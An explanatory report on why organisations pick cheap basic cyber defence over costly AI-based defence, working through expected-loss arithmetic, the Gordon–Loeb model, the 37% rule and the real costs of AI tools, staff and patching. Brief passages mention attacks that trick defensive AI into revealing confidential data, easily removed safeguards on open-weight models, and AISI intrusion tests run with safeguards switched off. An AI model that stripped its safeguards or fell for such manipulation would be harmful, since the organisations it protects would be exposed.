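# Why organisations choose cheap, weak cyber defence over costly AI-based defence

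## What choice does a defender face?

Cyber defence means protecting computers, networks and data from people who want to break into them. These include criminals after money, people working for states that want secrets, and people who do it for the thrill. Almost every organisation that owns a computer has to decide how much to spend on keeping attackers out. Any organisation that makes this decision is a defender, whether it is a bank, a water utility or a small accounting firm.

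Defenders differ widely in the money and staff they have. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, sorts them into national governments, operators of critical infrastructure, large organisations, and small or medium-sized ones. A large bank or technology company can pay skilled staff to watch its network day and night. A small organisation cannot afford a large team or the most skilled people, although a breach there can still do serious harm.

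Spending on cyber defence varies along a scale, but the problem is easier to think about as a choice between two packages, usually called strong and weak defence. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026) build a mathematical model on this simplification in *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*. Some defenders in the model have advanced AI that patches flaws automatically and predicts threats, while the rest rely on basic public tools.

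### Weak defence

Weak defence consists of measures that cost little or come free with software an organisation already owns. Updates repair known flaws in a program so that attackers can no longer use them. Extra login checks, such as a code on the user's phone, stop an attacker from opening an account with only a stolen password. Antivirus software looks for known malicious programs and blocks them. Clean backups let a firm restore its files instead of paying a criminal who has scrambled them, though they don't keep attackers out.

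The cheap package is weak only in that it stops fewer attacks than the expensive one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, spent the autumn of 2026 studying break-ins by attackers who use AI. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC concluded that good ordinary practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.

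That is good evidence for the basics, but ordinary good practice means doing them everywhere and all the time. Many organisations that buy the cheap package do them inconsistently. For example, one old server misses its updates, or a former employee's account stays open. Such gaps used to be fairly safe because nobody looked for them. According to the NCSC, an AI-assisted attacker can now find in minutes a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

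### Strong defence

In strong defence, capable AI does much of the work and people check it. A model reads the organisation's own software and probes its systems for flaws. It usually helps find more flaws than anyone can repair at once, so the AI ranks them by how easily an attacker could reach each one and how much harm would follow. The model then drafts a fix and tests whether the fix removes the flaw without breaking anything else. Other AI tools watch the network for odd behaviour, sort the alerts so that staff see the serious ones first, and block some attacks outright.

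Most of these functions appear in CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The NCSC has a similar picture of the future. Futurescot, a Scottish technology news site, describes it as "red" agents that hunt for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain breaches. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.)

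Much AI-based defence is still new. CSIS found that the strongest results came from pilots and controlled settings, and that there were few large deployments. The NCSC is building an AI system, Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses across government networks, but one of its senior technologists, Dave Chismon, warned in September 2026 that defence by AI agents was not ready to be relied on.

Strong defence needs people, for reasons Chismon gives in Martin's (2026) *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal because a break-in either works or fails, but a defender's tool often gets no such signal. It also acts on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote access for the whole staff, and a bad rule on the firewall (the filter between a network and the outside world) can stop part of the business. Chismon observed that some company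 boards would see little difference between that and an attack. So a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

Defenders have other reasons to be cautious about AI. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that generative AI comes with no guarantees about its behaviour, and that even experts cannot always predict what it will do. Attackers also target the defensive AI itself. CSIS describes attacks in which cleverly worded text makes a defensive system reveal confidential information. Organisations that want strong defence therefore also have to pay for staff who can tell a good fix from a bad one.

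A defender need not employ those people directly. Lohn notes that an organisation can contract out part of its defence, buying antivirus from one company and protection against floods of junk traffic from another. According to CSIS, small businesses that move their data to a large cloud provider can expect the same standard of protection there as big corporations, though their connection to the cloud may remain a weak point. A ten-person firm may therefore already have some strong defence included in the price of its email.

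### AI in late 2026

Finding flaws takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix or exploit them, and AI has become very good at it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds practice networks and has models try to break into them. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through a simulated company network with weak protection. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest network yet, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every run they completed, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could make them do.

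Defenders gain from the same abilities. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used free operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. He warned that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated flaws on a vast scale too (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The National Academies expects attackers to gain more in the near term, because AI can shorten the steps of an attack while installing a fix still requires teams to coordinate and take care. It thinks defenders could gain the advantage in the longer run if investment is sustained.

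Not everyone can use the strongest models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, it added safeguards because the model's cyber abilities could do harm in the wrong hands. Its sister model, Mythos 5, went to organisations that already had access to the preview, including Anthropic's cybersecurity partners, according to the trade publication ITPro. But anyone, including defenders, can download and run open-weight models, and CSIS notes that these either lack safeguards or have ones that users can easily remove. The attackers the NCSC tracked in the autumn often relied on cheap, capable open-weight models.

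### What protection buys

Protection lowers the probability of a successful attack, but no package, cheap or expensive, brings it to zero, because a defender has to cover every opening and an attacker needs only one. Four terms help in working out what that reduction is worth.

Expected loss is the probability of a successful attack over a given period multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a chain of dental clinics would lose $1 million if an attacker shut down its systems, and that with weak defence the chance of this is 4% a year. Its expected loss is $40,000 a year. This is an average over many years. In most years the chain would lose nothing, and about once every 25 years, on average, it would lose $1 million. If strong defence cuts the chance to 1% a year, the expected loss falls to $10,000 a year.

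Damage is hard to estimate in practice. *Who Pays?*, another CSIS paper, lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026. These are all large companies, and the ransoms don't include the cost of lost working days.

Risk exposure is how often a defender comes under attack and how much it stands to lose. The dental chain holds thousands of patient records and takes payments online. A village bakery with one computer has much less exposure, so the same antivirus subscription leaves the dental chain with much higher expected losses than the bakery.

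A payoff is what a choice is worth to whoever makes it, after costs and losses. Suppose the chain can buy weak defence for $20,000 a year or strong defence for $150,000. If a successful attack does $1 million in damage, adding expected losses brings the yearly total to $60,000 for weak defence and $160,000 for strong defence. Weak defence is the better choice, even though it lets through four times as many attacks. If the damage is $10 million, the totals are $420,000 and $250,000, and strong defence is better. The break-even loss, above which strong defence is worth its extra cost, lies between those two amounts of damage.

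An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. If an intruder takes over the chain's email and sends false invoices to its suppliers, the suppliers lose money, and the sums above don't include that loss. The suppliers also benefit, without paying, when the chain keeps the intruder out.

### Two meanings of "dominate"

Writers on this subject often say that weak defence "dominates", which can mean two things. In game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, an option dominates when it is the better choice whatever others do. Weak defence would dominate for the dental chain if it left the chain better off whether or not attackers struck, and the chain could then choose it without forecasting attacks. In looser use, the word means only that weak defence is more common, which can be true even if it isn't better, for instance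 because the alternative is hard to obtain.

Bashir and colleagues use the looser meaning. Theirs is an evolutionary game, a model in which players copy whoever does better, and they call an outcome dominant when the population spends most of its time there in the long run. Their formulas can still show whether weak defence is also the better choice whatever attackers do. A defender who comes under attack receives

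*p* × *B* − *C* − (1 − *p*) × *W*

where *p* is the probability that the defence holds, *B* the benefit of keeping it up, *C* its cost and *W* the loss if the attack succeeds. A defender whom nobody attacks receives *B* − *C*. In the paper's main example, strong defence has *p* = 0.82, *B* = 0.75, *C* = 0.41 and *W* = 0.22. For weak defence the values are 0.75, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.10. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers do not come from real firms.

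| Payoff to the defender | Under attack | Not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | 0.165 | 0.34 |
| Weak defence | 0.188 | 0.35 |
| Weak defence, with *W* raised to 0.22 | 0.158 | 0.35 |

Weak defence does better than strong defence in both columns, so here it dominates in the game theorist's sense too. The margin is thin, though, and depends on the odd assumption that a strong defender loses more than twice as much from a successful attack as a weak one. A single organisation has the same records and customers whichever package it picks, although organisations with more to lose may tend to buy better protection. In the bottom row, where the weak defender's loss is the same as the strong one's, strong defence is better under attack and weak defence is better otherwise. Neither dominates, so the right choice depends on how often attacks come.

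### Three reasons for choosing weak defence

An organisation may have weak defence because it cannot pay for anything better, because it has the money but finds that strong defence is not worth the price, or because it cannot get the tools or staff. These cases look alike from outside, and writers often fail to distinguish them.

One way to tell apart the reasons for weak defence is to imagine giving each organisation the full price of strong defence in cash, to spend as it likes. A water utility with a tight budget and a great deal to lose would buy strong defence at once. A firm of six accountants would rightly spend the money on something more useful to it. A hospital that cannot recruit a security engineer, or has no approval to use a restricted model, would have the money but still have weak defence.

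These organisations need different remedies. The utility needs a grant, a loan or a lower price. The accountants' choice serves their own interests, so the case for changing it has to rest on the costs it imposes on others. Changing it would require different incentives, such as a conditional subsidy or a legal duty. The hospital needs wider access, trained people, or a contractor who already has both.

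CSIS comes close to this division when it says that poorly resourced sectors lag because they often lack "money, urgency, and technical expertise". A firm may lack urgency because it has correctly judged its exposure to be small, or because it has never looked. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) leans towards the second explanation, blaming "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. That may well be true of many of them, but the NCSC's job is to reduce attacks, and it does not pay for the defences. Firms can also easily make honest mistakes because, according to the National Academies, there is no widely accepted way to measure what AI can do in attack or defence. Firms that have misjudged their risk need better information before anyone offers them money.

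Bashir and colleagues describe the weak defenders in their model as small businesses that cannot afford advanced tools, but the payoff formulas do not limit anyone's budget. Every ordinary defender can choose strong defence, and they drift towards weak defence because it has a higher payoff. The model therefore represents defenders for whom strong defence is not worth its price, and its results need some care when applied to organisations that are short of cash.

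Some defenders face more than one obstacle. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the market research firm Forrester, says that Mythos takes both approved access and "a hefty wallet". Removing only one obstacle may change nothing. If the hospital without a security engineer is also short of money, a grant will buy it software that nobody on its staff can check.

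## How much protection is worth buying for one organisation?

The simplest way to compare the two packages is to hold the chance of attack fixed and ask what the better one saves. Strong defence pays if

(breach probability under weak defence − breach probability under strong defence) × loss > extra cost of strong defence

Upgrading from weak to strong defence reduces an organisation's expected yearly loss by the drop in its yearly chance of a breach multiplied by the loss from a breach. Dividing the extra cost by that drop gives the break-even loss, which is how large the loss from a breach must be for the upgrade to cover its extra cost. The dental chain would pay $130,000 more for strong defence and cut its yearly chance of a breach by three percentage points, so its break-even loss is about $4.3 million.

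A furniture maker with smaller bills might pay £5,000 a year for weak defence, which leaves a 10% chance of a breach, or £60,000 for strong defence, which leaves a 2% chance. (These prices are invented, and real ones vary a great deal.) The extra £55,000 lowers the chance of a breach by eight percentage points, so the firm breaks even if a breach would cost it £687,500. If it has £300,000 at stake, the yearly total including expected losses is £35,000 with weak defence and £66,000 with strong defence. If it has £2 million at stake, the totals are £205,000 and £100,000.

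Doing weak defence well makes strong defence harder to justify, because the rule depends on the gap between the two probabilities. Suppose the furniture maker starts installing updates promptly and closing old accounts, and its chance of a breach falls to 5% at no extra cost. Strong defence would then lower that chance by only three percentage points, and the break-even loss would rise to £1.83 million. The NCSC's finding that good ordinary practice would stop nearly every attack it had studied therefore supports choosing the cheap package, at least for firms that apply it thoroughly.

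This comparison is also called return on security investment. Kianpour (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*, compares the costs a firm avoids with everything it spends, which for AI tools includes installation, training and maintenance. If the furniture maker's £60,000 covers only the licence and not these other costs, the true break-even loss is higher.

### From whether to how much

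A firm can also buy something between the two packages. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, treat spending as a sliding scale and look for the best point on it. Most later work on the question starts from their model, which has these parts:

- *L* is the firm's loss if a breach happens. Strictly, Gordon and Loeb multiply the damage by the chance that anyone attacks at all. The examples below assume that someone certainly will, so *L* is simply the damage.
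- *v* is the firm's vulnerability, the chance that an attack succeeds with the protection the firm has now.
- *z* is the extra money the firm spends.
- *S*(*z*, *v*) is the chance of a breach after the firm has spent it.

The model needs some assumption about how fast money reduces risk. One of the two that Gordon and Loeb work through is

*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* ÷ (*az* + 1)ᵇ

where *a* and *b* measure how much protection each pound buys. The net benefit of spending *z* is the expected loss it removes, minus the money itself:

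(*v* − *S*) × *L* − *z*

A firm should keep spending as long as the next pound takes more than a pound off its expected loss. When *b* is 1, the next pound removes *vaL* ÷ (*az* + 1)² pounds. Setting that equal to one pound gives the best amount to spend:

best *z* = (√(*vaL*) − 1) ÷ *a*

Suppose that *a* is 0.00001 per pound. Spending £100,000 then halves the risk of a breach, £200,000 cuts it to a third of its original level, and £300,000 cuts it to a quarter. Suppose also that *v* is 0.5, so the firm has an even chance of a breach this year with its present protection. The formula gives the following results for five firms that differ only in how much they could lose.

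| Loss at stake | Expected loss now | Best extra spending | Spending as share of expected loss | Breach chance afterwards | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £200,000 | £100,000 | £0 | 0% | 50% | £0 |
| £400,000 | £200,000 | £41,400 | 20.7% | 35% | £17,200 |
| £800,000 | £400,000 | £100,000 | 25% | 25% | £100,000 |
| £1 million | £500,000 | £123,600 | 24.7% | 22% | £152,800 |
| £10 million | £5 million | £607,100 | 12.1% | 7% | £3.69 million |

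The firm with £1 million at stake should spend about £123,600 and accept the remaining 22% chance of a breach. The firm with £200,000 at stake should spend nothing extra, even though it expects to lose £100,000 a year, because the first pound it spent would reduce its expected loss by exactly one pound and each further pound would reduce it by less.

"Nothing" here means nothing beyond what the firm already has. Gordon and Loeb assume that it has some basic security, such as a firewall and an IT manager who works on security part of the time. A firm whose best extra spending is zero should therefore stay with weak defence.

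Few managers know their *a* and *b*, but they can compare costs and savings in round sums. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) uses the example of an invented household-appliance maker that adds protection to each of its databases $1 million at a time. For a database worth $100 million with a 20% chance of a breach, the first million saves $10 million in expected losses, the second about $3.3 million and the third about $1.7 million. The fourth saves $1 million, exactly what it costs, so the firm stops there.

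### Why size matters

The threshold in the formula is a loss of 1 ÷ (*av*), or £200,000 in the example. Firms with less than that at stake should stay with what they have, because the benefit of protection grows with the size of the possible loss, while its price in this model does not. Halving the risk costs £100,000 whether the firm has £200,000 or £10 million to lose.

The effect would vanish if the price shrank in proportion to the firm. Suppose a firm with £200,000 at stake could halve its risk for £20,000, a fifth of what the firm with £1 million pays. It would then spend £24,700, the same share of its expected loss as the bigger firm. Some security products are priced this way, such as antivirus software sold per computer. A firm with 20 computers cannot hire a fiftieth of a security engineer, so an engineer's salary does not shrink with the firm.

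Fixed costs raise the threshold further. A fixed cost is one that a firm must pay before protection starts to work, such as the cost of connecting an AI monitoring system to its network. Gordon and Loeb leave these costs out of their main result but note that a large enough one would make it best to invest nothing. With a fixed cost of £50,000 added to the example, the firm with £1 million at stake still gains about £103,000 by investing. The firm with £400,000 at stake would have gained only £17,200 before the fixed cost, so it now does better not to invest. The threshold rises from £200,000 to about £583,000.

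AI-based defence has large fixed costs. Kianpour argues that it gets cheaper per system as an organisation spreads the cost of building and running it over more systems, and gives the American defence industry as an example. He also thinks growth can add costs, because each branch of the military has its own environment and staff to train. His argument is theoretical, and he offers no data on when the savings outweigh the added costs. A cloud provider can spread the fixed costs over thousands of small customers.

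More vulnerable information does not always justify more spending, either. Under Gordon and Loeb's other assumption about how money reduces risk, very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With $400,000 at stake and a similar price for protection, a firm should then invest only if its chance of a breach is between roughly 10% and 70%. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it the money reduces the risk too little. Their example of information too vulnerable to protect is a company's plan to sell a division, which so many employees and business contacts know about that no affordable measure would keep it secret.

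### The 37% rule

None of the firms in the table spends more than a quarter of its expected loss, which is the maximum whenever *b* equals 1. The maximum is about 30% when *b* is 2 and 35% when *b* is 10. As *b* grows, it rises towards 1/e, or 36.8%, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Gordon and Loeb's other assumption gives the same limit. Their result has become a rule of thumb that a firm should spend no more than about 37% of its expected loss on extra security.

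The percentage applies to expected loss, which is usually far smaller than the possible loss. A firm with £1 million at stake and a 2% chance of a breach has an expected loss of £20,000, so its spending ceiling is about £7,400. Gordon and Loeb remark that security vendors will naturally prefer to talk about the £1 million.

Lelarge (2012) proves in *Coordination in Network Security Games* that the ceiling holds much more widely than for Gordon and Loeb's two cases. Let *z* be the best amount to spend and *R* the expected loss that remains after spending it. The last pound spent reduced the expected loss by one pound, which is a fraction 1/*R* of the remaining loss. Suppose every earlier pound removed at least as large a fraction of the loss remaining at the time. Then the expected loss before any spending must have been at least *R* × e^(*z*/*R*). Spending as a share of that starting loss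 is therefore at most (*z*/*R*) × e^(−*z*/*R*), which is never greater than 1/e. It reaches 1/e only when the firm spends exactly as much as its remaining expected loss.

So the rule needs one condition, that no pound spent cuts the remaining risk by a larger proportion than the pounds before it. This is called log-convexity. Separate safeguards that each stop some share of attacks fit it well. For example, login checks might stop half of all break-ins and an email filter a third of the rest. A sensible firm buys whichever is better value first, so the proportional gain per pound shrinks as it spends more.

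The condition can fail when measures work only in combination. An AI system that finds flaws does little for a firm until somebody can repair them, so money spent on repair staff may cut risk by more than the money spent on the software did. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues review the exceptions in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (2021). Kjell Hausken showed in 2006 that the best level of spending can exceed 37% when the first sums achieve little and later ones achieve more, and that it can jump from nothing to a large amount. Yuliy Baryshnikov's 2012 work, sometimes cited alongside Hausken's, instead helps to explain when the rule holds by tying it to log-convexity.

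Hausken dropped some of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions to get these results. Willemson's 2006 paper, *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, gives a counterexample that keeps them. Suppose a firm expects to lose £100,000 to a threat that it could remove completely for the same sum, and the first pounds it spends reduce the risk most. In the limiting case the firm should spend £50,000, half its expected loss, which leaves £25,000 of expected loss. Willemson then adjusts the curve relating spending to risk so that the risk never quite reaches zero, as Gordon and Loeb require, and the answer stays the same. Relaxing one technical condition about the curve's smoothness brings the share of expected loss worth spending as close to 100% as one likes. In that extreme case the risk falls in almost a straight line, and each pound removes slightly more than a pound of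 expected loss until almost nothing is left.

The choice between weak and strong defence also breaks the 37% rule. If the furniture maker has £1 million at stake, its expected loss under weak defence is £100,000. Strong defence costs £55,000 more, which is 55% of that loss, but it is still worth buying because it cuts the expected loss by £80,000. If the firm had just enough at stake to break even on strong defence, the extra cost would be 80% of its expected loss. A manager who applied the 37% rule to this all-or-nothing purchase would wrongly turn it down.

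The rule is therefore a reasonable check on spending that a firm can add gradually, but a poor one for a large package. Nobody has shown that real protection follows the curves that produce the 37% figure. Willemson sees no reason to assume that the two original curves match any real case, and Krutilla and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Farrow and Szanton call the curves' shape an empirical question.

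### Firms that secure their own AI

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on securing it. Wider use raises output, but it also gives attackers more ways in and lets them do more damage once inside.

Write *D* for how widely the firm uses AI and *s* for what it spends on securing it. In Choi's model the chance that an attacker gets in through the AI is *D* ÷ (*D* + *s*). The damage is *λ* × *D* × *θ*, where *θ* is how capable the AI is and *λ* is how severe a breach would be given the firm's controls. The best dedicated spending is zero whenever *λθ* is 1 or less. Above that it is

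best *s* = *D* × (√(*λθ*) − 1)

When *λθ* is 0.8, for example, the firm spends nothing specifically on securing its AI. When it is 4, the firm spends one unit on security for each unit of AI it uses, which halves the chance of a break-in through the AI. Choi stresses that a firm spending nothing on AI security still keeps its ordinary protection. It leaves only the additional risk from AI uncovered, because covering that risk would cost more than it saved.

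This threshold is the same as Gordon and Loeb's. Dividing the top and bottom of *D* ÷ (*D* + *s*) by *D* turns it into their formula with *b* and *v* both equal to 1, and *λθ* takes the place of *vaL*. Choi's result therefore applies theirs to AI but is not separate evidence for it. Any doubt about the shape of their curve also applies to this threshold.

Choi's model adds the firm's choice of how much AI to use. Choi assumes that firms give more capable AI wider access to data and systems before their controls are ready for it. If a breach would be severe enough, better AI can therefore lead a firm to use less of it. Suppose *λ* is 2 and the firm's organisational readiness to benefit from AI is also 2. At a capability of 0.5, its best level of use is 1.5. At a capability of 2, that falls to 1, because the cost of security and breaches has grown faster than the gain in output. At a capability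 of 8, it rises to 3. Limiting what each system can reach removes the dip if it lowers *λ* to 1 or less.

Choi does not model AI used for defence. But an AI tool that patches live systems also needs wide access to them, so a firm with poor controls might reasonably hesitate before installing one.

### What the formulas leave out

These calculations assume that attackers do not change their behaviour in response to defences, and they leave out losses to customers and suppliers. They also omit several things that could change the answer even for a single firm facing a steady threat.

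A firm's budget can limit how much protection it buys. The firm with £1 million at stake should spend £123,600, but it may have only £30,000. If protection improves gradually with spending, it should spend all £30,000, and it still gets more than half of the possible gain. If the only option is a £60,000 package, £30,000 buys no improvement. A small budget also affects how a firm should divide its money. Huang's *Economics of information security investment in the case of concurrent heterogeneous attacks* compares attacks aimed at a particular firm with opportunistic ones that hit whoever is easiest. A firm with little money does better to put most or all of it into stopping one kind. It should choose targeted attacks if its systems are open and highly connected and its potential loss is large compared with its budget.

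Some losses would close the firm. Gordon and Loeb exclude such catastrophic losses from their model and assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average results. Suppose the furniture maker has £600,000 at stake. That is below its break-even loss, so weak defence is cheaper by £7,000 a year on average. But if the firm has only £400,000 in reserve and cannot borrow, a single breach would close it. Its chance of lasting ten years is about 35% with weak defence and 82% with strong defence. Most owners would gladly pay £7,000 a year for that difference. They could also count the whole value of the business as part of the loss, which would put the firm above its break-even point.

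Insurance is another way to survive a large loss. According to Krutilla and colleagues, Mazzoccoli and Naldi added it to the Gordon–Loeb model in 2020. They found that some firms do best with insurance alone, while others should combine it with security spending and pay considerably more for the insurance than for the security.

The original model also covers a single period and treats everything a firm buys as worthless by the end of it. Krutilla and colleagues let software, equipment and skills last for several years, which makes protection cheaper to hold. If these assets lose 30% of their value a year and the firm's cost of capital is 5%, the firm with £200,000 at stake, which should spend nothing under the original model, should hold about £69,000 worth of protection and spend about £20,700 a year maintaining it. The amount at stake above which protection is worth buying falls from £200,000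 to £70,000.

That argument is weaker for tools that soon go out of date, as AI tools may well do. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) also extends the model, to allow for a sudden change in technology, and concludes that the possibility of such a change can lower the best level of spending today. A firm that expects much better and cheaper AI defence next year has some reason to wait.

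Poor estimates do the most harm near the threshold. Gordon and Loeb admit there is no simple way to estimate the probabilities their model needs. Suppose the firm with £1 million at stake believes its chance of a breach is 25% when it is really 50%. It spends £58,100 instead of £123,600, and the mistake costs it only about £27,000 a year. If it believes the chance is 10%, it spends nothing, and the mistake costs it £152,800 a year. An all-or-nothing purchase is more sensitive to such errors, because any error that carries the firm across the break-even point leads it to choose the wrong package.

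Some firms buy strong defence only after a breach. In the formulas, a past breach changes nothing by itself, because the money is already lost and the chance of another breach is the same. If strong defence is worth buying afterwards, it was usually worth buying before, unless the firm learned something about its risk from the breach. Suppose the furniture maker has £500,000 at stake and cannot tell whether its chance of a breach under weak defence is 2% or 18%. It thinks the two are equally likely, so it estimates the chance at 10% and rightly chooses weak defence. After a breach, the 18% figure becomes nine times as likely as the 2% one, and the firm's estimate rises to 16.4%. The break-even loss drops from £687,500 to about £382,000, which is below the £500,000 at stake, so strong defence becomes the better buy.

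## What does strong AI-based defence cost, and who uses it?

The break-even loss depends on how much more strong defence costs than weak defence, and the price on a vendor's website is a poor guide to that difference. A defender pays for running the AI models, licences, skilled staff and fitting the tools into its existing systems. It also pays for time wasted on false alarms and for remediation, which means fixing a known flaw and installing the fix on every affected system. Running the models has become one of the cheaper items.

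### Running the models

AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. In April 2026 Anthropic priced Claude Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. A program with a million lines of code contains roughly ten million tokens, so having the model read it once would cost about $250, plus the cost of its output.

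Searching code once with AI is rarely enough. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes a search of OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the fair price is the total divided by the number of findings, or a few hundred dollars each.

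Costs were similarly low in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final, in August 2025, DARPA planted flaws in real open-source software. The finalists' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, and also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. Each task was a body of code that might contain several flaws or none, so this is not the cost per flaw.

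Both searches examined open-source code, which anyone can copy and attack on a spare machine. A water utility has private software and old equipment that must keep running, so searching there probably costs more.

### Licences

Most defenders buy a finished product and don't see token prices. In 2025 Microsoft charged $4 an hour for each unit of computing used by Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security staff. Microsoft suggested starting with three units, which cost about $105,000 a year if run day and night.

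In November 2025 Microsoft announced that customers on its top business subscription would get a monthly allowance of these units at no extra charge. A large company that already paid for that subscription could use the assistant for almost nothing, while a firm on a cheaper plan still had to upgrade or pay by the hour. The extra cost of the AI licence therefore depends heavily on what a firm already buys, and it tends to be lower for firms that spend more on software.

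### Skilled staff

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of an information security analyst at $124,910 in May 2024. Benefits make up about 30% of what American private employers spend on staff, so a typical analyst costs about $178,000 a year in total. Watching a network around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs, and at least five after allowing for holidays and sickness. Five analysts cost about $890,000 a year.

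The dental chain's whole budget for strong defence was $150,000, which would not pay for one analyst. A firm of that size has to share analysts with others by hiring a managed service provider, a company that runs computer systems for many customers. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that 64% of small businesses and 70% of medium ones had an outside security provider, against 42% of large ones, which may rely more on their own experts. Smaller organisations valued having someone on call outside working hours. A medium-sized construction firm said its provider had begun to search for flaws and fix them.

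In the smallest firms, nobody may be able to judge the provider's work. DSIT spoke to the person most responsible for cyber security in each organisation. That person worked specifically in IT in only 3% of businesses with fewer than ten employees, and was more often the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager. Several small businesses relied on friends and family for advice.

### Fitting the tools in

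An AI monitoring tool is useful only after someone has connected it to login and network traffic records, decided what it may change by itself, and tested it with the firm's other software. The price of this work varies with the age and condition of the firm's systems. A large manufacturer told DSIT that its machines ran on software too old to meet Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard. A small health and care business said it could not simply find "18 grand" for new computers. If the furniture maker had to spend £18,000 on new computers before it could install the AI tools, its extra cost in that year would rise from £55,000 to £73,000, and its break-even loss from £687,500 to £912,500.

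The defender should also check that the AI tool is safe. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), based on a survey of executives and security leaders, found that the share whose organisations assess the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. Some of these organisations check a tool only once, and 29% of all respondents said they had no process for checking. Skipping the check makes strong defence look cheaper, but it leaves the organisation exposed to attacks on a tool that may have wide access to its network.

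### False alarms

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity, so even an accurate tool raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a firm's network records 100,000 logins a month and two come from intruders. A tool that catches both and wrongly flags one in a thousand legitimate logins will raise 102 alarms, of which 100 are false. At 15 minutes each, checking them takes staff about 25 hours a month.

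Reports of software flaws pose the same problem. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the effect of AI-written reports on curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. By July 2025, only about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year described a genuine flaw. Three or four people each spent at least half an hour on every report. At that rate, finding one genuine flaw took at least 30 hours of skilled work, which would cost about $1,800 at the American median wage. DARPA's contestants spent about a twelfth of that on a task.

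The curl figures are close to a worst case, because strangers sent the reports in the hope of a reward and many had not checked the AI's output. Later in 2025, a researcher who used AI tools more carefully sent curl a list of problems that led to dozens of fixes. A firm that runs its own tools can filter the results before they reach its engineers, but someone has to set up and supervise the filter. Nordqvist (2026), in *Large businesses are far more likely to use AI for cybersecurity*, suggests that buyers ask how a product performs in their own environment, not just how many alerts it produces in a demonstration.

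### Fixing what the tools find

Finding a flaw is now often cheaper than fixing it because a search is easy to automate. A firm can run a thousand searches at once on copies of a program, and a failed search harms nothing. A fix takes more steps:

1. Someone confirms that the flaw is real and works out how serious it is.
2. A programmer, or an AI with a programmer checking its work, changes the code without breaking anything that depends on it.
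3. The software's maker tests and releases the new version.
4. Every organisation that uses the software tests the update on its own systems and installs it, which may mean stopping work while machines restart.

AI has sped up the writing of fixes, and the systems in DARPA's contest submitted their patches in 45 minutes on average. But every organisation that uses the software still has to install the fix, which takes staff who know what else runs on each machine. When Anthropic published its results in April 2026, the makers of the affected software had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. That share should have risen since, because many of the flaws had been found only weeks earlier and people had to check each one before reporting it. Even so, Mythos Preview had found potential flaws far faster than the makers could fix them.

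Once a fix exists, many defenders are slow to install it. DSIT found that only 34% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days. The share was 56% among medium businesses and 73% among large ones. These figures cover policies, and actual practice may be worse.

Defenders can also install fixes too fast. Organisations are hurrying to patch flaws that AI has found, and hurried patches can cause faults. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The US director of national intelligence blamed hurried patching of AI-found flaws for the outage at the NSA, which has far more expertise than most defenders. Such patching may also have caused other outages that week,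 though Microsoft said AI had not caused its own. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused them, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026).

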